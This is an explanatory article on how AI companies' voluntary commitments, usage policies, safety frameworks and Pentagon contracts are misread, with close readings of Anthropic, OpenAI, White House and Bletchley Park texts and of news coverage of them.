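# How journalists, users and employees misread AI companies' voluntary commitments

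## The kinds of promises AI companies make

AI companies publish rules for their customers, plans for handling dangerous models, and pledges to governments. Many of these documents contain voluntary commitments, which are public promises about a company's own conduct that no law required when the company made them. People often learn of these promises from headlines or summaries, and what they come to believe can differ from what the company wrote.

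The claim that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bans weapons use is nearly right. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section headed "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" that lists many forbidden activities. But earlier on the same page, Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with some government customers when it judges the safeguards adequate. A reader who assumes the ban covers every defence ministry is therefore misreading the policy.

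### Four kinds of text, and whom they bind

The text in that example is a usage policy, the rules a company sets for what customers may do with its AI. Some companies call it an acceptable use policy. It mainly binds the customer. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which compares the policies of 30 developers, explains that developers include these rules in their terms of service or a model's licence, so anyone who accepts the terms accepts the rules too. An older set of Anthropic's commercial terms allowed customers to use its service only if they complied with the policy, required them to make reasonable efforts to ensure their own users complied, and let Anthropic update the rules.

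A ban on some use mainly obliges the user, and it commits the company to less. When Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may" warn the user or slow, suspend or end their access, but it doesn't have to. A few sentences in these policies do cover the company's own conduct. Anthropic, for example, writes that it will report child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it detects any. Outsiders also learn little about what happens to people who ignore the bans. Klyman reports that of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, all published what they prohibited but only three disclosed how they enforced it.

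A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Examples include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The promises within a single framework can vary a great deal in strength. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A statement like "Anthropic's framework requires strong security" may therefore be true of only one column of a table in the framework.

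Some of these commitments are no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices align with new legal requirements, including California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A law may therefore come to require part of what a company first promised voluntarily.

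Pledges to governments also bind the company, usually with no penalty for breaking them. The best known are the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The signatories agreed, among other things, to have both their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did afterward.

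Other governments and later administrations have also collected pledges. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This promise was stronger on paper. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had yet to define. In September 2026 six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, centred on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) both describe it as a continuation of self-regulation.

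Readers cannot always tell whether a government is the other party to a pledge. The newest pledges, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, appeared under the headline *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. But LaCasse reports in the article that a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

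A company that breaks the pledge could face legal action even though the pledge itself sets no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has in the past treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as deceptive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) raises this possibility but says only that breaking the commitments "could expose" a company to such a case.

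Statements by executives in interviews, on stage or before a legislature often bind nobody. A chief executive might say that the company would stop if its models became too dangerous, but usually without specifying which models, how dangerous, or who would decide. A successor can also take a different view. The FTC may examine such remarks for deception, since it has warned that it will watch generative AI companies' public statements. But it is harder to show that someone broke a promise when the promise is vague.

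### Six questions about scope

To understand a promise, a reader needs to know its scope, meaning who and what it covers, as well as the kind of text it appears in. They can work out most of the scope by asking six questions.

1. Whom does it bind? Anthropic applies its usage rules to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through another firm's app. The White House commitments concern only the companies that signed.

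2. Which models does it cover? Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, the White House limited them to models more powerful than any then on the market, so those clauses applied to no existing product on the day of signing. For the companies that joined that September, Wang and colleagues report, the yardstick became each company's own most advanced model.

3. Which customers does it cover? A firm in a restricted industry may negotiate a more permissive contract. In that case, Klyman argues, the firm and its clients know the real terms, while regulators and the public may go on believing that the published policy governs all use.

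4. What triggers the duty? In August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that a model still in preparation, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities as its framework defines them. Failing to rule something out is a much lower bar than demonstrating it, and a promise can hang on either.

5. How long does it last? The 2023 signatories meant their commitments to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Anthropic calls its safety framework a "living document" and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026.

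6. Who judges compliance? Under Anthropic's framework the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", the employee in charge of carrying the policy out, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the board and a separate trust must also approve in some cases. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. That review does not cover whether the results were safe. The White House text names no judge.

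Companies often leave one or two of these unanswered, and readers supply the missing answer for themselves.

### Overreading, underreading and accountability

Overreading a commitment means reading it as promising more than its wording does. For example, a company might write, "We will test every model we release to the public for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon." A reader concludes that the company will hold back any model that the test shows can give such help. But the company promised only to run the test and didn't say what it would do with the result.

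It is easy to infer from a promise to test a model that the results will affect its release, and the wording of real commitments encourages this. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its flaws. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found no explicit rule in the text on how the findings should affect a decision to release, though they concede it is "natural to assume" that the findings would.

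Underreading is the opposite mistake of treating a binding text as empty or as narrower than it is. Suppose a small software firm builds a tool that automatically rejects rental applicants. The AI supplier's usage policy requires a qualified person to review such decisions, but the firm's owner saw the rule and took it for public relations. The policy is part of the contract, so when the supplier closes the account, the owner has no good answer. People who dismiss every pledge to a government as "only voluntary" may be making a similar mistake, if the law firm is right about the FTC. "Voluntary" describes how the company came to make the promise, not whether breaking it has consequences.

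Both errors matter for accountability, which here means the ability of outsiders to learn what a company did, compare it with what the company promised, and penalize a breach. If any one of the three is missing, the other two are of little use. Wang and colleagues had difficulty with the first when they scored 16 companies on the White House commitments using the companies' own publications. A score of zero on an item meant that they had not found sufficient public evidence. The company might have done the work without disclosing it, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, no signatory had promised to publish such evidence. Comparison was also difficult because the commitments included no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Wang and colleagues also observe that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance.

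### Misreadings, breaches and revisions

When a company does something that surprises people, they tend to call it a broken promise, but the company may have kept the promise or revised it. The invented company with the biological weapons test breaks its promise if it releases a model to the public without running the test. If it runs the test, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway, it has kept its promise, and anyone who feels betrayed misread the text, though the release may still be reckless. If it deletes the sentence containing the promise in March and releases an untested model in April, it has revised the promise. Critics can fairly object to the deletion, but the promise was no longer in force when the model was released.

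Companies often revise their commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. After an update in April 2025, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. A description of the "medium" limit that was correct in March 2025 was out of date by May.

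Anthropic's framework has changed in a similar way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now says that the earlier version committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and that it has since separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

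Usage policies change too, and these changes alter the customer's obligations. After users complained that a blanket limit on political content hindered research and civic education, Anthropic narrowed the rule to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that target voters.

The text of a commitment often has no definite meaning. In the seventh of the 2023 commitments, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". One reader could take this to mean more staff and another that the team can block a launch, and the wording doesn't settle which is right. Wang and colleagues had to develop their own specific criteria before they could score the companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much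 of a commitment". When the wording is this vague, there may be no single correct reading. It seems fair to call a reading mistaken only where the text rules it out, and to attribute other disagreements to the drafting.

When the White House commitments were new, Ee and O’Brien thought it was too early to tell whether they would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Misreadings of such promises could likewise either reduce or increase the pressure on companies. People who believe a company has promised more than it has may feel falsely reassured and put less pressure on it. Or the generous reading may spread, and critics, customers and officials may come to hold the company to it, even if its lawyers intended something narrower.

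## What the documents say when read closely

One sentence near the top of the 2023 White House commitments accounts for much of what they leave out. The version for the companies that joined that September, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the signing company.

The word "current" is ambiguous. Suppose that on the day a company signs, its best model scores 50 on a test of overall ability. A year later it releases a flagship that scores 80, and a year after that a small, cheap model that scores 60. If "current" refers to the day of signing, the promises cover both new models. If it refers to the day of each release, they don't cover the small model, because the company has already released one that scores 80. The signing-day reading seems more natural, but the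 White House gave no date and no way to measure overall power. A model that is worse than its predecessor at most things but much better at biology would be hard to classify under either reading.

Some of the commitments are narrower still. Companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", which excludes models kept for their own staff. They promised to publish their safety evaluations, but could withhold results on dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible. They promised watermarks or similar marks only for audio and visual content, and only from systems introduced after they develop the marking method. Until a company has developed a method, it has promised only to work on one. The security commitment is wider in one respect, since it covers the weights of unreleased models.

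The last two commitments concern research on societal risks and the use of AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. They mention no particular models, so the scope sentence doesn't limit them. They would also be very hard to break, because the companies only "commit generally" to some aims and "agree to support" others.

The commitments also have no clear end date. They are meant to lapse once comparable regulations arrive, but the White House didn't specify whose. The wording supports a signatory who argues that California's SB 53 has already ended part of its promise. It also supports a critic who answers that one state's transparency law leaves much of the list untouched, or that the companies had federal rules in mind.

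The White House also asked companies to report the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their models. As Klyman points out, it did not require them to forbid any particular use or to enforce the rules they set. Companies make those decisions themselves in their usage policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a page on how the company meets its pledges, mentions regular updates to its usage policy.

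### Usage policies in 2024

The broadest comparison of usage policies, by Klyman, is now out of date. It covers the rules of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Klyman looked first in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, and then in any separate document that those texts made binding. From these Klyman listed 127 distinct prohibited uses and marked which ones each developer explicitly mentioned. Anthropic mentioned the most, at 69. OpenAI mentioned 46, Meta 44, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates 6.

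All 30 developers forbade content that breaks the law, which covers many uses that shorter lists of prohibitions don't mention, so a longer list isn't necessarily stricter. But the policies differed enough to mislead anyone who knew one and assumed the others were similar. Only seven developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but not Google, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Google did, however, forbid "tracking or monitoring people without their consent".

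Google had one standalone policy for its generative models, while Meta put its rules in the licence for a particular model, Llama 2. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights and run the model on their own machines, and developers who release models this way have few ways to see how people use them. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, so a court might not enforce such a licence. Some of Meta's wording was nonetheless very broad. It prohibited uses related to the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" where they risk death or injury, and Klyman argues that a robotics company turning spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have broken the rule. The licence also required users to cover third-party claims against Meta over their use of the model. The text therefore consists largely of users' promises to Meta,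 although it looks like a promise by Meta about safe use.

Companies can remove such bans as easily as they add them. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. That November, *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) described military contracts as a prize that AI companies from Meta to OpenAI were pursuing.

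In 2023, three of ten developers disclosed how they enforced their rules. Klyman also reports a newer count, from May 2024, when ten of fourteen disclosed some high-level details about enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven whether they gave users a reason. That is an improvement, but a company could be among the ten without revealing how many accounts it had closed or why. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. This might mean that nobody broke the rules, Google wasn't looking, or it dealt with violations under another policy. Klyman suggests that some firms may publish usage policies partly as public relations, since a rule costs nothing if the company doesn't invest in enforcing it.

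### Anthropic's policy and its exceptions

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, is far more specific about military work than a general ban on weapons. Anthropic forbids users to develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and to put weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles. It also forbids "battlefield management", but in the section on surveillance, as an example of targeting or tracking people or their property without consent. Someone who reads only the weapons section will miss it. When the phrase is quoted alone, readers may take it as a ban on any software that helps an army run a battle, but in context it seems to be about software that tracks people and their property.

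Anthropic adds that its rules concern how people use its products and do not exclude any industry outright. An army or an arms manufacturer could therefore use Claude under the ordinary terms to translate manuals or run its payroll. Readers who conclude from the weapons ban that Anthropic turns away military customers are reading too much into it.

Anthropic describes its main prohibitions as "universal" and as applying "to all users and use cases". But a clause a few paragraphs later lets it "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal authorities. Anthropic doesn't list any prohibition that must remain in every government contract, so the limit is its own judgement of what is adequate.

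Anthropic already had the clause in the version that took effect on 6 June 2024. It seems unusual. In *Government Customer Use-Restriction Carve-Out*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks technology companies' terms, labels it unique among 325 platforms.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published around the time the clause appeared, gives a little more detail about what the company allows. It announced contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military activity. All other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons". At the time, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of risk in Anthropic's safety framework.

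Anthropic's *Safeguards* also lists a help centre page called "Exceptions to our Usage Policy". The wording that readers quoted from this page during the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is similar, but adds domestic surveillance to the restrictions that remain. It introduces the permission for foreign intelligence analysis with "for example", and readers disagreed about what that implied. Some understood the page to mean that the bans on weapons, disinformation and domestic surveillance stay in force in every government contract. Others argued that Anthropic was giving one arrangement as an example, and that another contract could relax other rules.

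The first group's reading of the help page is more natural, because "all other" restrictions is a sweeping phrase. The second group can point to the policy, which sets no such minimum. If the two texts conflict, it isn't clear which one a customer could rely on, and a signed contract would presumably override both. The public can't settle this without seeing the contract.

The version of a policy in force at the time also matters. In January 2026, the month of the US raid in Venezuela that press reports later linked to Claude, the version in force was the one Anthropic had announced in August 2025 and put into effect on 15 September. When it announced that version, Anthropic wrote that it still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and that its new language on law enforcement did not change what it allowed. Anyone who quotes the current wording on targeting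 or fire control against events in January needs to check it against the older text, which Anthropic links from the top of the policy.

The differences between versions can be hard to judge from a summary. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, with new examples drawn from misuse in areas including weapons development and surveillance. It also introduces a section on deceptive campaigns, but explains that the company had already prohibited this conduct under several other headings, so a new heading doesn't prove that a rule is new. An existing rule, however, appears to have changed in substance. In 2025 Anthropic said that its extra requirements for high-risk uses applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing. They now apply to anyone who uses its products for certain recommendations about individuals, including the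 ranking of job applicants.

### The two red lines

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused the Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not accept: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. People soon called these the company's red lines, though its usage policy prohibits much more.

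The red line on surveillance has two qualifiers, "mass" and "domestic", and Amodei wrote in the same passage that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. The usage policy has neither qualifier and forbids tracking "a person" without consent, wherever that person lives. An agency that used Claude to follow one suspected smuggler abroad through phone records would break the usage policy but would not cross the red line.

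The red line on weapons covers only systems that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Amodei described partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, as "vital to the defense of democracy". The red line doesn't cover a drone that picks out a target and waits for an officer to approve the strike, although the current usage policy forbids using Claude to build that drone's targeting software.

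Amodei also did not permanently reject fully autonomous weapons. In the statement, he said they "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that AI systems "today" are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making the systems more reliable. If the technology and oversight improved enough, the stated objection would no longer apply. A headline saying that Anthropic refuses to help build killer robots would be accurate for 2026, but a reader who took it as a permanent promise would be mistaken. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values, did not depend on how well the models work.

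For an ordinary customer, the usage policy matters most, and it forbids much more than the red lines do. For a government customer with a tailored contract, the policy may forbid much less than it appears to, though how much less is uncertain. Amodei stated that the two uses had "never been included" in Anthropic's contracts with the Department, which doesn't mean that the contracts allowed everything else. But the same statement lists operational planning and cyber operations among the Department's uses of Claude, while the exceptions Anthropic had described publicly were for foreign intelligence analysis. The ordinary policy may already have permitted the other uses, since planning a supply route breaks no rule and users may test systems whose owners have authorized it, or the contracts may have contained wider exceptions. What Anthropic published is consistent with either explanation.

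### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement the next day. *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal only hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. A day later, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The post also reproduces part of the contract, whose language is weaker than the red lines.

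It begins by allowing the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line has no such condition. If the Department's own policy permits a weapon to act without human control, this clause doesn't prevent OpenAI's model from directing it.

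OpenAI anticipated the worry that the government might change the rules. It said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpt supports this only in part. A sentence about testing cites a directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. A clause that OpenAI didn't publish may fix the date for these as well.

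OpenAI also relied on how the models are deployed. It supplies them only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. It keeps control of its safety filters, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. These measures may be better protection than a clause, because they don't depend on how a lawyer reads "human control". But they are features of one deployment, and a later agreement could provide for a different one.

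On surveillance, the February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which left room for monitoring with some constraints and for monitoring of information that isn't private. Amodei had just pointed out the second gap, noting that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to the contract. It bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The new clause doesn't contain the word "mass", so on its face it protects a single American as well as a population, and it is broader than OpenAI's own red line or Anthropic's. But "intentionally" leaves out monitoring that is a by-product of something else, and the clause opens with "consistent with applicable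 laws", which a government lawyer could try to read as a qualification.

OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the clauses it quoted.

The texts give the following answers to the six questions about scope.

| Text | Whom it binds | Which models | Which customers | What triggers the duty | How long it lasts | Who judges |
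|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, September 2023 | The companies that signed | Where a commitment mentions models, those more powerful than the company's best | No distinction | For testing and reporting, a major or significant public release | Until regulation on the same issues | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | Mainly users | All its products | Everyone, except governments with tailored contracts | A forbidden use | Until the next version | Anthropic |
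| Amodei's statement, February 2026 | Anthropic | No distinction | The Department of War | Mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | For weapons, while reliability and oversight fall short | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's published Pentagon terms, March 2026 | OpenAI and the Department | Models in the classified cloud deployment | The Department, without agencies such as the NSA | Intentional domestic surveillance, or directing weapons where rules require human control | No period in the published clauses | OpenAI, which monitors use and can end the contract after a breach |
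| Google's policy, April 2024, from Klyman | Users | Its generative models | All users, unless a private contract differs | A forbidden use, such as tracking people without consent | Until Google changes it | Google |
| Meta's Llama 2 policy, April 2024, from Klyman | Anyone who accepts the licence | Llama 2 | All licensees, unless a private contract differs | A forbidden use, such as weapons work | As long as the licence applies | Meta, which sees little of the use |

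The last column lists no independent judge. A court might hear a dispute over one of the contracts or licences, but only if one of the parties brought the case.

### What the contracts and emails add

The Pentagon's AI contracts are hard to find. The Pentagon tends to buy AI through Other Transaction Agreements. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, explains that these awards are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal spending. Outsiders can compare some of the contracts with the companies' public texts because a news outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

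The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on the more than 400 pages that the lawsuit produced, many heavily redacted. The documents cover agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", with applications from logistics to "warfighting". All four also agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and likely future developments, forecast risks, take part in simulated crises and give feedback on its AI strategy. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

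None of this necessarily breaks a usage policy, which contains almost nothing about what the company itself will do for a customer. Readers who took a ban on weapons development to mean that the company would keep its distance from the armed forces inferred something the policy didn't say. The companies' announcements didn't help them correct that impression, and The Intercept describes the official statements of 2025 as short on details.

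Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI proclaimed "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She takes the contracts as evidence against the red lines. The documents do list autonomous systems, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as an area in which the companies would refine their models. But an autonomous system could be a supply truck, and Anthropic's red line has never covered weapons that keep a human in the loop. The contracts don't show that either company agreed to cross its own line, though they do show that the companies worked more closely with the military than most readers would have guessed.

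The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) covers a contract that is more awkward for OpenAI. In a version labelled "P00003", the Pentagon describes models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request. OpenAI had assured the public that it was not supplying models with their guardrails off.

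OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to that language. It calls the document an early draft, and says that it rejected the phrase and that the Department removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that wrote that that version was not the final text. The Department has since said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. So there is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but no firm evidence that OpenAI promised them. The update of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

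The Intercept also concludes that OpenAI's deal ultimately allows any use that the government considers legal. That is a fair summary of the opening clause and the limit on weapons, but it fits the March addition less well. According to Amodei, buying Americans' location data is currently lawful, yet the added clause rules out using the system for surveillance with such data. A sceptical reader may therefore think the contract restricts less than it does, unless the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" turns out to cancel that restriction.

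OpenAI's post also leaves out smaller details. It mentions engineers who would work alongside the government, but according to The Intercept, the contract specifies that they can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. The post also omits the original deal's two-year term.

Even less is public about Google. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that Google was among the seven companies that signed agreements for classified military networks in May 2026. Google had dropped its principle against weapons and surveillance technology the year before. In September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's contract for classified work, so outsiders could not compare its terms with Google's public policy.

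Anthropic's private position is better documented. A court case over its break with the Pentagon led to the release of emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei as consistently ruling out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". The emails match the public statement on this point, and they make it more likely that these two red lines, not the long list in the usage policy, were the limits that mattered in the negotiation. In Constantin's account, the two sides weren't arguing about battlefield management or tracking people abroad.

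The difference between the policy and the red lines mattered in practice. The Intercept cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". Neither red line rules out that use, as long as people decide what to strike. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

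OpenAI says its filters let it "independently verify" that the military respects its red lines. The February amendment to its contract has a section titled "System Oversight" that might explain how, but the government redacted all of the section's text before releasing the document.

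## How news reports retell the commitments

Few people read usage policies, and even fewer read redacted contracts. They rely instead on reporters, who may have had little more than a speech to work from. In November 2023, a prime minister announced a set of shared principles so strongly that much of the press reported them as a promise by the leading AI companies.

### What was agreed at Bletchley Park

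On 2 November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, closed the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that until then only the companies that made new AI models had tested them for safety. He then announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models.

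Sunak didn't specify which models he meant or whether a company would have to wait for the results before launching one. Working together could mean a long examination or a few hours with a chatbot. Still, a listener could reasonably have concluded that the companies would hand over each new model for testing before launch. He added that the partnership was based on "a series of principles".

Those principles are in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK government published the same day in its role as chair of the session. It names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and "acknowledged" that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Under the statement, developers are responsible for devising and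 conducting safety tests. The sentences about outside testing mostly concern governments, which "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that it happens and "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in the capacity to do it.

The statement doesn't commit any company to give a government access to a model. The participants did acknowledge, among other points, that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". A company that refused every outside tester would be acting against a principle it had endorsed. Critics could fairly fault it for that, though this is a less serious charge than breaking a promise.

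The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), described the outcome more enthusiastically than the government's statement did. In the release, countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". Its next paragraph is closer to the statement, with both sides having "recognised" that they had a crucial role to play. Two company leaders quoted in the release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, but neither he nor Hassabis mentioned giving it a model before release.

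### The promises nobody published

The companies may still have promised something, even though the sentence is missing. Sunak had already raised access in May 2023, at a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials examine their latest models before release. In June he announced that the three companies had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

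Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but had not settled what it meant in practice. They first asked for the model weights, which the companies refused to hand over. The government dropped the request once officials realized they could run their tests through a chat interface. They then worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. In the compromise that TIME describes, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information.

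"Early or priority access" is also weaker than "before release". A company could give British testers access a week after launch, but ahead of other researchers, and argue that it had given them priority.

Six days after the summit, members of Parliament questioned Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for it. His testimony, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), gives the strongest version of the agreement on record. Clifford said that the companies would work with governments, including national security officials, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford answered that anyone who read the statement from the second day would see that "they agree to provide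 access consistent with pre-deployment testing".

The published statement contains no such sentence. Clifford had helped prepare the summit, so he may have been describing what the people in the room understood, or the separate access agreements that the government was still negotiating with the three companies, which he called "very complex documents". He also said that the summit deal was "a non-binding agreement" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

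"The agreement" could mean at least three things: a public statement of principles, a vague promise that three companies made in June, or private documents that were unfinished at the time of the summit. News reports rarely distinguished between them.

### How reporters described the deal

Some reporters were careful to attribute the claim of an agreement to Sunak. Reuters reported that Sunak "said" governments and companies had reached agreement, so its report was accurate whatever the companies had signed. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) also attributed the claim to him in its headline, and added that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

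TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) was the most useful account for readers who wanted to know the agreement's scope. It warned under the headline that "details were light". It pointed out that Sunak had already announced access in June and had not explained how the new agreement differed from the old one, "if at all". He also had not said whether governments would get the weights or only a connection to the finished model.

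Other reports presented the companies' promise as a fact. The Philippine news site Rappler opened its report by saying that leading developers had "agreed to work with governments to test new frontier models" before release. Several paragraphs later, it said more narrowly that governments and companies had agreed "on the principle" that models should undergo rigorous assessment. A Press Association story, published as LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), follows a similar pattern. The word "vet" in the headline suggests that someone could reject a model, but the story itself calls the agreement non-binding and accurately summarizes the statement as acknowledging that both sides should have a role in external testing.

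The law firm Pinsent Masons used the boldest wording. Its news service reported in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that models from some of the leading companies "will be examined by government officials". "Will" and "regime" both suggest a procedure that a company can't decline. A compliance officer at a small AI firm might have read this and started preparing for inspections that no law provided for.

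Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) got a different part of the scope wrong. It attributed the testing agreement to 27 governments and counted China among the countries that Britain had brought together to test models. The larger group, including China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI, the day before. Rappler correctly reported that China was not a party to the statement on testing. But Axios also reported that the agreement was non-binding and that it wasn't clear which models would be tested, or when.

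In several of these reports, the headline or first sentence overstates the commitments and later text corrects the overstatement. People who read to the end would have had a fair idea of the deal. This handful of articles can't show how common the pattern was.

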